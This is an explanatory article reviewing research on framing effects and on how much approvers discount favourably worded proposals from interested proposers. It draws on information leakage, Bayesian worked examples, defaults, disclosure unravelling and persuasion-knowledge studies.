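# Do people discount favourable framing by a proposer who wants approval?

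## What does it mean to discount a favourable frame?

A manager who asks a board to approve a plan can often describe its record in two truthful ways, such as "succeeds in 90% of cases" or "fails in 10%". Each description is a frame, one of several truthful ways to describe the same option or outcome. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which two groups of people read different frames. The groups often judge or choose differently, and this difference is called the framing effect.

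Most of these experiments leave out the manager's desire for approval, which matters in the boardroom. The manager is the proposer, who describes a course of action and asks the approver, here the board, to accept it. A person, an organisation or an AI system can fill either role. The proposer's stake is whatever the proposer gains from approval, such as a budget or a promotion. To discount a frame is to give it less weight because of who chose it and why. For example, a board that keeps the manager's stake in mind may give "succeeds in 90% of cases" less weight than it would if an outside auditor had said it.

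The board cannot escape the problem by insisting on a description without a frame. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Psychology of Framing* that every message must take one form and not another, so anyone who describes a plan has to choose how to frame it. The choice is often careless or innocent, but when the speaker has a stake in the outcome, the listener has some reason to wonder about it.

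### Three kinds of framing

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted framing experiments into three kinds, and researchers still use the scheme.

Attribute framing concerns a single property of a single thing, as with the manager's 90% and 10%. The standard example is ground beef. Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, found that consumers rated beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat", though the gap narrowed once they had tasted it. Levin and Lauriola, in *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing*, cite an earlier study in which consumers valued "80% lean" beef at 8 cents a pound more than "20% fat" beef. Duchon, Dunegan and Barton (1989), in *Framing the Problem and Making Decisions*, gave experienced engineers,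 scientists and managers a decision about research and development funding, varying the wording but not the facts. People who read different frames made different funding decisions and saw different amounts of risk.

Risky-choice framing needs a certain option and a gamble. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. A group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option.

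Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional gain or loss matters less to them the further it is from that point. Saving 600 lives feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Losing 600 lives feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so they prefer a two-thirds chance of losing 600 to losing 400 for certain.

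The 50-point swing between the two groups is larger than later work usually finds. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of this type of problem, in which 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. The effect also depends on one-sided wording. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, which covers 81 variants of such problems, reports that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options mention only the good half of the outcome, only the bad half, or both.

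Goal framing concerns the reasons for doing something. A doctor can tell a traveller that taking a drug will protect against malaria, or that not taking it will leave the traveller unprotected. Many proposals are framed this way ("approve this and we keep the client" or "refuse and we lose the client"), but the evidence that goal framing has an effect is poor. Kühberger reports that the meta-analyses find very small differences, most of them statistically insignificant.

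A favourable frame does not always influence people, so sometimes there is no effect to discount. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman found this in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, using a representative sample of 3,510 American adults. Some respondents read about a social problem in negative or positive terms, for instance that 20% of Americans live too far from a hospital to get adequate emergency care, or that 80% live close enough. The negative wording made people angrier, by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and more worried. Other respondents also read about a policy, described as either raising the good figure from 80% to 90% or cutting the bad figure from 20% to 10%. This wording made no detectable difference to support for the policy on any of the four issues tested. A proposer who wants approval may therefore gain more from framing the problem than from framing the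 remedy, but this is an inference from one study with invented policies and no named proposer.

### Equivalence and emphasis

Another distinction cuts across these kinds and matters more for an approver. In equivalence framing, the two descriptions are logically the same, so if one is true the other must be. In emphasis framing, they are not, and the speaker stresses some true considerations over others. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of families who lose their homes. A politician can dwell on the children's right to safe housing or on the cost of emergency shelters. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a listener can't work out the cost of the shelters from a statement about children's rights.

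An equivalence frame, by contrast, contains all the information a listener needs to undo it. If the manager says the plan has a 90% success rate, the board can subtract that from 100% to get a 10% failure rate. It can then consider both numbers and check whether its opinion of the plan has changed.

Most people who could do this sum seem not to do it. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman describe a study of lung cancer treatments whose figures match the manager's. Some respondents read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period; others read that 10 die. Both groups also got equivalent longer-term figures and the same information about radiation therapy, during which nobody dies. Of those who read the survival version, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality version. Tversky and Kahneman concluded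 that people do not spontaneously translate outcomes into a common frame, whereas the eye does correct for a change of lighting.

Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, found that the frame had a large effect on the choices of less numerate people, even after accounting for how attractive they found each option separately. The choices of highly numerate people followed almost entirely from those separate ratings. However, Kühberger cites the same study as a sign that numeracy makes little difference, so it is weak evidence that a numerate board would resist framing.

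Numeracy alone is not enough to see through an emphasis frame. Suppose the manager says that the plan is the fastest available but leaves out that it is also the most expensive. The board can learn the price only by asking or looking it up, and it must first suspect that something is missing. If people who heard about speed and people who heard about price differ in their approval, that is also not clearly a mistake, since the two groups learned different things. Equivalence framing is therefore the cleaner test of whether wording alone affects people's approval. However, ordinary persuasion relies heavily on emphasis, and about nine in ten of the frames in political experiments were emphasis frames, according to a review that Brugman summarises.

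### Four steps that are easy to confuse

"People see through spin" can mean several things. An episode that Tversky and Kahneman took from the economist Richard Thaler helps separate these meanings. Shops were going to pass on some of the cost of handling credit cards by charging customers more for paying by card than in cash. Representatives of the card industry asked that the difference be called a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge". The request made commercial sense because consumers give up a discount more readily than they accept a surcharge.

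A shopper who reads "cash discount" notices the frame when they realise that the same price difference could be called something else. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people are "normally unaware of alternative frames" and of how those frames would affect their preferences.

Noticing the stake, which is separate from noticing the wording, means realising that card companies earn money when people pay by card and so have a reason to prefer one label. Many shoppers distrust card companies without ever thinking about the word "discount", while others may notice the wording but never ask who benefits. Research on persuasion knowledge, which is what people believe about the motives and tactics of those who try to influence them, deals largely with noticing the stake.

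Next, the shopper has to give the label less weight when choosing between cash and card. Recognising the industry's motive does not guarantee this, because someone can explain the motive and still find the card price tolerable when it does not look like a penalty. Survey reports that people saw through a label are therefore evidence that they noticed the motive, but evidence of discounting has to come from their judgements or choices.

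The last step is to lower the frame's weight by the right amount. A shopper who resents the label may refuse to use a card even when the card is worth its price. Warning people risks this kind of over-correction, in which they discount so much that their judgement errs in the opposite direction. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described seemingly contradictory results in a survey of research on forewarning, quoted in the essay *Overcoming Bias*. Making people aware of a bias removed it in some studies, but not reliably.

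### Measuring the discount

To find out whether people discount, an experimenter needs four groups. Two of them hear the favourable or the unfavourable frame from a neutral speaker, and two hear the same frames from a speaker with a stake. The discount is then

**discount = 1 − (framing effect with an interested speaker ÷ framing effect with a neutral speaker)**

The figures below are invented.

| Speaker | Approve after "succeeds in 90%" | Approve after "fails in 10%" | Framing effect |
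|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Manager with a stake | 62% | 50% | 12 points |

The effect falls from 20 points to 12, so the discount is 1 − 12/20, or 40%. The discount would be 0% if the manager's wording affected people as much as the auditor's, and 100% if it had no effect. A negative discount would mean that the frame had a larger effect when it came from the manager. A discount above 100% would mean that the effect had reversed, with the manager winning fewer approvals with "succeeds in 90%" than with "fails in 10%".

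The measure captures discounting of the frame but not general distrust of the speaker. Suppose the manager's approval rates had been 55% and 35%. The board would have been warier of the manager than of the auditor and approved less often under both frames, but the framing effect would still have been 20 points, so the discount would have been 0%.

Converting success rates into failure rates is not discounting either. An approver who always does this will show no framing effect with any speaker, so the formula divides zero by zero. The same problem arises when the framing effect with a neutral speaker is tiny, as it was for the policies that Sahn and colleagues tested. The classic experiments alone are also not enough to calculate a discount. The disease problem, for example, compares two wordings but does not compare a neutral speaker with an interested one.

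The ratio is imprecise even when the neutral effect is sizeable. With 300 people in each of the four groups, the 40% in the example would have a 95% margin of error of about 46 points either way, so the data would be consistent with anything from no discount to a very large one. An experiment can therefore find "no significant discount" when people are discounting substantially. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 6,000 people per group.

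Whether 40% is the right discount depends on how much of the original 20 points was a mistake, and neither 0% nor 100% is correct by default. On the valence account, a frame works by calling up good or bad associations, whoever the speaker is. If so, the wording should not have affected anyone's judgment, and the board should correct for the auditor's phrasing as fully as for the manager's. But Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent frames can give the listener relevant information beyond the frames' literal content, which they call information leakage. If auditors tend to say "succeeds" about plans that impress them, it is sensible for the board to view a plan more favourably when an auditor uses that word.

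A stake can weaken that signal without eliminating it. If a manager would say "succeeds in 90%" about any plan, the board learns nothing from the wording, and the right discount is 100%. A manager who profits only if the plan works may choose words just as the auditor would, in which case the right discount is 0%. Most proposers presumably fall somewhere between. The 40% discount in the example was too small if the manager's choice of frame justifies a 5-point difference in approval, which would make 75% right, and too large if it justifies 15 points, which would make 25% right.

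## What does a speaker's choice of frame reveal when the speaker has a stake?

How much a board should discount a manager's wording depends on what it could learn from the same words if the manager had nothing to gain. Psychologists have studied speakers with nothing to gain, using cups of water, dice and basketball players, but they disagree about why frames affect people. Their rival explanations imply different reactions to a speaker with a stake.

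### What listeners learn from a neutral speaker

When a cup is filled to the halfway line, "half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent, but McKenzie and Nelson showed in 2003 that people don't use them interchangeably. Speakers tend to call the cup half empty if it used to be full, and half full if it used to be empty. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues report in their 2025 review, *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, that listeners pick up on this habit. People who read that someone had called a glass "half empty" were more likely to infer that it had been full before. "Half empty" was also a stronger clue than "half full", because people usually describe containers by how full they are. In medicine, too, people were more likely to infer that an old treatment had saved fewer patients when they read that the new one had a 50% survival rate than when they read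 that it had a 50% mortality rate.

Information leakage depends on speakers' habits in choosing frames. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two frames information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. A framing effect is a sign of irrationality only if the frames are information equivalent, and logically equivalent frames often are not.

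Sher and McKenzie state the condition in terms of probability. Let A be a frame, and let C be a fact that matters to the decision, such as the plan being better than its rivals. Suppose speakers are more likely to use A when C is true than when C is false:

**P(A | C) > P(A | not C)**

Bayes' rule then implies that C is more probable after the listener hears A than after they hear the alternative frame. The further apart the two probabilities are, the more the listener learns.

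In one experiment, some participants had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had a die with five black sides and one white. Each participant rolled six times and described the result. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of those with a single black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than expected.

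Listeners seem to respond to this habit without thinking about it. In another experiment, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then were asked to set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had been full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

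A speaker's words can also reveal an opinion. In the research-funding experiment by Duchon and colleagues, people gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie studied how speakers choose between these frames. They described either an outstanding team or a hopeless one, gave both the same record, and asked participants to report it to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to mention the successes when the team was described as outstanding. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think the speaker is impressed. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation.

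These experiments don't show whether the inference causes the framing effect or just accompanies it. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a basketball player described as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. One group rated the player's value and showed the usual framing effect. Another group, the estimators, read one of the two descriptions and guessed how often a typical player scores. Those who read "made" tended to guess lower, which made this player look better by comparison. The experimenters then paired each estimator with a new participant, who read the estimator's guess and the full record (made 40% and missed 60%). Although the new participants all saw both descriptions, they valued the player more if their partner had read "made". Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, concludes that inferences alone are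 enough to produce the effect.

They may not be the only cause, but a second experiment suggests that they matter a great deal. People who knew basketball well had less need to guess what a typical player achieves, and they showed a much smaller framing effect than others when judging the player. When they judged a medical treatment, the frame affected them as much as it affected everyone else.

### If frames work by association

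The valence account explains framing effects by the frame's good or bad associations, whether or not there is a speaker. In *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing*, Kreiner and Gamliel contrast it with an attention account, in which people focus on the half of the information that the frame mentions and neglect the other half.

The explanations predict different results when the speaker has a stake. If framing works only through associations, "succeeds" should sound as good from the manager as from an outside auditor, and the measured discount should be zero. If it works through inference, the manager's wording should affect the board less than the auditor's, provided the board realises that the manager might have used it for any plan. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments in which framing effects were consistently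 weaker when speaker and listener were competing than when they were cooperating. However, Leong found no weakening when people learned that a computer had picked the frame at random.

Such results support a role for inference, but they cannot settle the dispute. A pleasant word may sway people who then correct for it because they distrust the speaker, so a discount is compatible with the valence account. The lack of a discount is also compatible with information leakage, because a listener may draw the inference too quickly to stop it. Leong quotes a comparison that Sher and McKenzie made with facial expressions. If a nervous disorder curls the corners of someone's mouth upwards, a friend who knows about the disorder may still get the impression of a smile. Similarly, a board might know about the manager's bonus and still get the impression that the manager admires the plan.

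Frames that use equally pleasant words but imply different things give better evidence for inference. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "girls are just as good as boys at math". The sentence asserts equality but makes boys the standard of comparison, and swapping the two groups makes girls the standard. In experiments with 1,593 people, readers more often credited a group with greater natural ability when it was the standard. Both versions contain the same words, so good and bad associations can hardly explain the difference.

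Holmes and colleagues also tested how well each reader could infer a writer's beliefs from such a sentence, and predict which sentence a writer with given beliefs would choose. Readers who did better were more likely to accept the implied message, which is discouraging if we hope that perceptive people see through a frame. In the experiment about girls and boys, those who judged the standard group more able had answered 80% of the test correctly on average, against 70% for those who chose the other group.

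In the same experiment, the framing had less effect on the 71% of readers who named one of the equality sentences as the part of the text that had most influenced them. Of these readers, 51% thought boys were naturally better at maths when boys were the standard, and 29% when girls were, a gap of 22 points. Among the rest, the figures were 77% and 35%, a gap of 42 points. But when the sentences compared children from Montana and Wyoming, about whom people had no such stereotype, the framing affected both groups of readers similarly. Holmes and colleagues infer that people discount a hint when they have a reason to object to it, though they describe this evidence as indirect. A manager's obvious stake might give a board such a reason, but the experiments cannot confirm this because the sentences came from a news-style report whose author had no declared interest in the answer.

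### Is it a mistake to let wording matter?

McKenzie and colleagues argue that typical framing effects are not errors. They are usually called errors because they violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the options should lead to the same choice. In their view, the principle depends on the assumptions that frames convey no relevant information and that rational preferences are complete, meaning that a person always prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent. Real preferences are vaguer. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. Similarly, a board's priorities may not settle which of two plans is better. The board could then choose different plans under different wordings without ever choosing the worse one.

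This defence is less reassuring when the speaker has a stake. A manager who exploits vague priorities may never get the board to accept a plan that is worse by the board's own standards, but can still win most of the decisions that those standards leave open. Over a few years, those decisions could cover a large share of the budget.

Many people think it is reasonable to be influenced by wording. In one experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, participants read about a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart made clear that the two statements were equivalent. Just over half of the participants thought it would be in the patient's interest to let the doctor's choice of words influence her, and reading arguments for and against this made no significant difference. In another experiment, 45% of participants rated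 ground beef differently depending on whether it was labelled "85% lean" or "15% fat". The experimenters then showed everyone the two labels side by side and explained that only the wording differed, but just 15% changed a rating.

The case for heeding a doctor's wording depends on the doctor's motives. Participants who read the argument for heeding it learned that speakers usually describe outcomes in negative terms when they consider them relatively bad. But a surgeon paid for each operation may prefer to say "cures 80%" whatever they think of the operation. The doctor in the experiment had no such fee, so we can't tell from the participants' answers whether people would take one into account.

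### How far a stake should weaken the signal

An invented example shows how large the allowance should be. Suppose the board has considered the plan's 90% success rate but not yet the manager's choice of words, and it puts the chance that the plan is good, meaning better than the alternatives, at 0.5. A neutral speaker uses the favourable frame for 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. Out of 50 good plans and 50 bad ones, this speaker would describe 40 good plans and 15 bad ones favourably, so hearing the favourable frame should raise the board's estimate to 40/55, or 0.73. The speaker would describe the other 10 good plans and 35 bad ones unfavourably, so hearing the unfavourable frame should lower the estimate to 10/45, or 0.22.

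Now suppose the speaker is a promoter who uses the favourable frame for all 100 plans. Because 50 of those plans are good, the board's probability that a given plan is good should stay at 0.50 after it hears the frame.

A real board seldom knows which speaker it is dealing with. Say it sees a 60% chance that the manager is a promoter and a 40% chance that the manager chooses words as a neutral speaker would. The manager's probability of using the favourable frame is then

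- for a good plan: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92
- for a bad plan: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

Good and bad plans were equally likely to begin with, so after a favourable frame, the chance that the plan is good is 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.72), or 0.56. An unfavourable frame has probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 if the plan is good and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 if it is bad. After an unfavourable frame, the chance that the plan is good is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.28), or 0.22, the same as with a neutral speaker.

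| Chance that the manager is a promoter | Chance the plan is good after the favourable frame | Chance the plan is good after the unfavourable frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.50 | never heard |

Promoters never use the unfavourable frame, so suspicion weakens only the good news. A manager who volunteers "fails in 10%" cannot be a promoter, so the board can interpret the words as it would an auditor's. The favourable frame raises the chance that the manager is a promoter from 60% to 73%.

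The correct discount can differ between favourable and unfavourable frames. With a neutral speaker, the two frames leave the board's beliefs 0.51 apart. With the suspect manager, the gap is 0.34, so if approval rises in step with belief, the correct discount is 33%. All of that discount should apply to the favourable frame, which raises belief 0.06 above 0.50 when the manager uses it, compared with 0.23 when the neutral speaker does. A board that discounted both frames by a third would give the manager's praise too much weight and the manager's admissions too little.

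The board in this example can also over-correct. Even if it suspects that the manager is a promoter, hearing "succeeds in 90%" should lower its estimate below 0.50 only if the manager uses favourable wording more often for bad plans than for good ones, perhaps because weak plans need more help. If the manager used it for 90% of bad plans and 70% of good ones, the board's estimate should fall to 0.70 ÷ 1.60, or 0.44.

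Admissions can lose their value too. Once promoters notice that boards trust people who mention failures, they may mention a few minor failures however good or bad the plan is. The unfavourable frame would then no longer prove that the speaker is neutral.

### What speakers with an aim choose

Most framing experiments have studied only listeners, so they cannot show whether real proposers resemble the promoter. Van Buiten and Keren (2009), in *Speaker-listener incompatibility*, studied both speakers and listeners with Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Talk of lives saved makes listeners favour the certain option, so a speaker who wants them to gamble should talk about deaths. But speakers consistently preferred the positive frame, which helped to promote the certain option but not the risky one.

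Van Buiten and Keren attribute the mismatch to the fact that speakers compare both frames before choosing one, while listeners hear only the chosen one. The mismatch disappeared when speakers and listeners all saw both frames, or all saw only one.

Sher and McKenzie found a little more skill at framing in some preliminary experiments with the same problem. Participants who had to promote the certain programme chose the "saved" wording more often than those who had to promote the gamble. Both findings can be right, since a speaker may tend to use positive words in general and use them even more when they help the speaker's case.

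In another of these experiments, participants said which programme they preferred and then described both to an imaginary committee, wording each one as they liked, without having to persuade anyone. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The committee could therefore learn something about a speaker's preference from the wording. That preference is useful evidence about the programme if the speaker holds it because the programme would save more lives, but not if the reason is a consulting contract.

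The board's calculation depends most on how often people who are trying to persuade use positive words for bad options. Later, similar experiments give a rough idea. Of 62 people who had to recommend one of two options, 84% chose positive wording when both options were attractive hotel stays, and 58% did so when both were punishments for a traffic offence that the person had not committed. If the board replaced the neutral speaker's 80% and 30% with these rates, the favourable frame would raise its estimate from 0.50 to only 0.59. This figure is only an illustration, because the sample is small and the scenarios are very unlike a boardroom decision.

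The speaker's task also strongly affected the wording. In a scenario about government support for new businesses, 82% of those who had to recommend a policy described the policies by how many businesses survive. Only 29% did so when they had to recommend against the rival policy, although the two tasks had the same goal. Positive wording is therefore partly a sign that the speaker is recommending something, which a board considering a proposal already knows.

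### Do proposers know which default will work?

A proposer can influence a decision without changing the description by choosing the default, the option that takes effect if the approver does nothing. For example, a proposer might say, "We will go ahead on Monday unless you object." Defaults can also convey a recommendation. Leong describes research in which people who thought others ought to be organ donors were more likely to make donation the default, and people facing that default inferred that whoever set it held this view.

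An approver has reason to suspect a default only if proposers know how defaults work, and researchers have disputed whether they do. Zlatev and colleagues argued in 2017 that people often fail to use defaults well. In 11 studies, they asked more than 2,800 participants to steer someone else towards a particular option. Participants often did no better than chance at picking the more effective default.

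McKenzie's research group replied in 2021 that the tasks had been confusing. In one of them, participants played a chief executive who wanted a new employee to take either the better-paid of two jobs or the one with more holiday. They chose between two messages, each of which told the employee to imagine already having one job and then listed the advantage and drawback of switching to the other. Participants who made the desired job the default therefore also had to draw attention to the other job. When the group repeated this task, 39% of participants chose the desired job as the default, compared with 62% when the group simply asked which job to assign automatically.

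In a separate test, the group added the advantage and drawback of staying in the current job to the confusing message. The share of effective choices rose from 44% to 57%. People did much better in an everyday case. When they had to text a friend about lunch and wanted a particular restaurant, 88% proposed it and invited the friend to object.

The reply is persuasive, partly because 79% of participants chose well in the simplest of Zlatev and colleagues' own tasks. It does not show that people are expert at this. All the participants in the 2021 experiments were students at one Californian university, and 62% is not far above guessing. But an approver who faces a simple default, such as a deadline after which a plan goes ahead, can reasonably assume that the proposer knew what effect it would have.

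### Facts that the speaker leaves out

In the cases so far, the speaker has disclosed the relevant figure and chosen only how to phrase it. When a speaker withholds a fact, a different argument applies, which economists call unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published it in 1981.

Suppose an independent auditor has given each manager's plan a score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Managers can show the board their score or stay silent, but they cannot fake it. If the board assumes that a silent manager has an average score of 50, every manager with a score above 50 does better by revealing it. The managers who are still silent then have scores between 0 and 50, so the board should expect 25. Everyone above 25 now has a reason to reveal their score, which lowers the board's estimate to 12.5, and this continues until only managers with the very worst score have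 nothing to gain by revealing it. A sceptical board should therefore assume that a silent manager has a very low score.

The argument holds only if disclosure puts little burden on the manager, the board can check what it sees, and the board knows that the manager has the score. If some managers never received a score, silence is weaker evidence of a bad one. The board must also be sceptical of silence, and in experiments recipients often are not sceptical enough.

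Unravelling applies well to emphasis frames. If a manager praises a plan as the fastest available but never mentions its price, the board should suspect that the price is high, because a manager with a cheap plan would have said so.

The inference that a speaker who leaves something out is hiding bad news does not apply to logically equivalent wording. A high audit score sets a good plan apart because a manager with a low score cannot produce a high one. But any manager can use a favourable frame, and even one whose plan works only 40% of the time can truthfully say "succeeds in 40%". A manager who says "succeeds in 90%" has not hidden the failure rate, since the board can work it out by subtraction. The board would be over-correcting if it took the missing words "fails in 10%" as a sign of something worse.

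The board has reason to be sceptical about the benchmark. When a neutral speaker says a plan "succeeds in 90%" of cases, the wording suggests that 90% is high for such plans. The same wording is poor evidence of that when it comes from a manager who wants approval. But the manager may well know how often comparable plans succeed and be able to prove it. If so, and the manager offers no comparison, the board can fairly suspect that the comparison is unflattering.

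## Do people notice a persuasive motive, and what does correcting for it require?

The calculations so far assume that the board asks itself why the manager chose the words "succeeds in 90%", but real listeners may not. Consumer researchers have studied when people become suspicious, mostly in shoppers dealing with salespeople, and social psychologists have studied what happens when people try to correct for an influence on their judgement. Most of their experiments involve compliments, likeable speakers or irrelevant numbers, so applying them to a favourably worded plan takes some inference.

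### What people know about persuaders

Early theories of persuasion included little about what ordinary people know of persuaders' goals and tactics. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, tried to fill that gap by describing the topic, agent and persuasion knowledge that a recipient brings to a sales pitch. A board judging a proposal uses topic knowledge when it recalls how similar plans have done, and agent knowledge when it recalls that the manager proposing it tends to exaggerate. Persuasion knowledge is more general and covers persuaders' motives and tactics, how well the tactics work, and whether they are fair.

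Persuaders have all this knowledge too, and people switch easily between the roles. A board member may read one proposal and write another on the same day. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems trace the model back to the "schemer schema", Wright's 1986 name for consumers' scepticism about marketers.

The "change of meaning" is the part of the model that matters most for framing. Someone who doesn't recognise a feature of a message as a tactic just responds to it. Once they recognise it, they start to think about what the speaker is trying to achieve, and the feature means something different to them. A board may first hear "succeeds in 90%" as a fact about the plan, and later as a sign of what the manager wants the board to think about. In the earlier example of the suspected promoter, those words were evidence both that the plan was good and that the manager was a promoter, but a board that hasn't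 recognised the tactic considers only the evidence about the plan.

People can recognise a tactic without rejecting the message. Friestad and Wright call the recipient's response "coping", which means pursuing one's own goals in the encounter, such as forming an accurate opinion. A board could decide that the manager's wording is both a tactic and a fair description.

### When people suspect a salesperson

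People can know a lot about sales tactics and still accept a compliment as sincere. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that suspicion depends on how readily a selling motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity the person has to spare.

The researchers varied how obvious the motive was by changing when a salesperson flattered a customer. The salesperson more obviously has something to gain from a compliment before the purchase than after it. To vary mental capacity, they compared the flattered customers with observers, who are free to think about the salesperson's motive because they don't have to keep up a conversation and choose a product.

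When the flattery came before the purchase, both targets and observers became suspicious and thought the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterwards, targets were less suspicious than observers. Even busy people therefore seem to notice an obvious motive, but they tend to miss one they have to infer.

Chen Xing reports in *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* that targets became more suspicious if something unrelated to the sale had already made them think about persuaders' motives, but that thinking about tactics in general did not have this effect. If the same is true of boards, reminding members of the manager's bonus may make them more suspicious than a course on framing would.

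Targets and observers differ in more than mental capacity. A compliment is pleasant to receive, so targets may have been less willing to doubt it. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) isolated the effect of mental load by giving some participants an extra task. Participants listened to someone read a political speech that the reader had been required to give. Those without the extra task took this requirement into account when they judged the reader, but those with it did not. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people first identify what someone is doing, then infer what it implies about that person, and finally correct for the circumstances. Correction is the easiest of these steps to disrupt.

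Menon and Raghubir (2003), in *A Mere-Accessibility Framework*, found a similar pattern in a different kind of judgement. People often judge things by how easily examples come to mind. Giving them a reason to disregard this ease can remove its influence, but not when they lack the mental resources to process that reason. Likewise, a board member who is short of time may notice the pleasant wording without considering the reason to doubt it.

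*Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge* reports experiments in which people intent on avoiding mistakes were more vigilant than people intent on making gains, but only when an advertiser's manipulative intent was moderately obvious. This difference disappeared when the experimenters primed everyone to be suspicious.

### Lower liking or better judgement?

In their meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), Martin Eisend and Farid Tarrahi found that most results show persuasion knowledge makes people cope more actively with persuasion and evaluate marketers' actions less favourably, though the findings vary considerably. In a companion analysis of 162 data sets, *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge* (2022), they found that persuasion knowledge rises with advertising spending up to a point and then falls.

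A less favourable evaluation is an improvement only if the original was too favourable, and a rating of a salesperson's sincerity has no correct answer to compare it with. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, found across 61 papers that labels on sponsored content made attitudes to the brand less favourable. But people may have resented the advertisement without judging the product more accurately. The advertisement's wording may also have swayed them as much as it would have without the label, because people can distrust a speaker without discounting the framing.

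Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, say the field has demonstrated many effects that apply to advertising in traditional media but still needs a theory to explain them. They suggest drawing on accounts that separate fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They also want researchers to study content marketing, where the sales message is less obvious. A board paper is even less like a magazine advertisement than content marketing is, so these effects may not carry over to it.

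Persuasion knowledge can also make people more trusting. Across four studies, Isaac and Grayson's *Beyond Skepticism* found that people who drew on their persuasion knowledge judged a persuader more credible when the tactic was credible. This is good judgement, since a board that understands persuasion should be reassured when a manager invites an outside audit.

A better test of judgement compares how people react when a motive is present and when it is absent. Main, Guo and White ran such a test in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings* (2019), using a table of free chocolates in a business school. The man at the table told some passers-by that he was a consultant for the chocolate company and others that he was a student research assistant. A hidden observer timed how long each of the 84 participants stayed.

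| Participant's background | He is a research assistant | He works for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Has worked in sales | 3.69 minutes | 2.83 minutes |
| Has not worked in sales | 3.10 minutes | 3.13 minutes |

Only people who had worked in sales responded to the motive. Main and colleagues think that the others are defensive towards anyone who seems to be selling something. How long people stayed does not clearly support this, because those without sales experience stayed longer with the company's man than the former salespeople did, and may have ignored what he said about his job. A separate group, asked directly, rated the company's man more likely to be selling something, by 5.48 to 3.41 on a seven-point scale. Many people may therefore recognise a stake when asked about it but otherwise fail to act on it. However, time spent at a table is only a rough measure of judgement, and people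 who choose sales jobs may differ from others in ways besides their experience.

People can also be too suspicious. In a scenario study reported in Main's *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, customers adjusted accurately for flattery before a purchase but reacted more negatively than was warranted to flattery afterwards. Main and two colleagues then tested 102 people buying sunglasses at a kiosk. Clerks flattered buyers before or after the sale, or just chatted with them (Florida State University, 2007). Buyers distrusted the flattery at both times.

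These results are hard to reconcile with Campbell and Kirmani's finding that customers were trusting. The findings may differ because Campbell and Kirmani compared customers with observers, whereas Main compared them with a standard of how much suspicion was justified. That standard is debatable, because a clerk may flatter someone who has already paid so that they will shop there again or keep the sunglasses.

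Trying harder to spot persuasion does not ensure accuracy. Across five studies in *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, Khon, Johnson and Hang (2020) found that people with a stronger drive to make sense of their surroundings saw persuasion both where it existed and where it didn't, while people with more ability to do so had more accurate beliefs.

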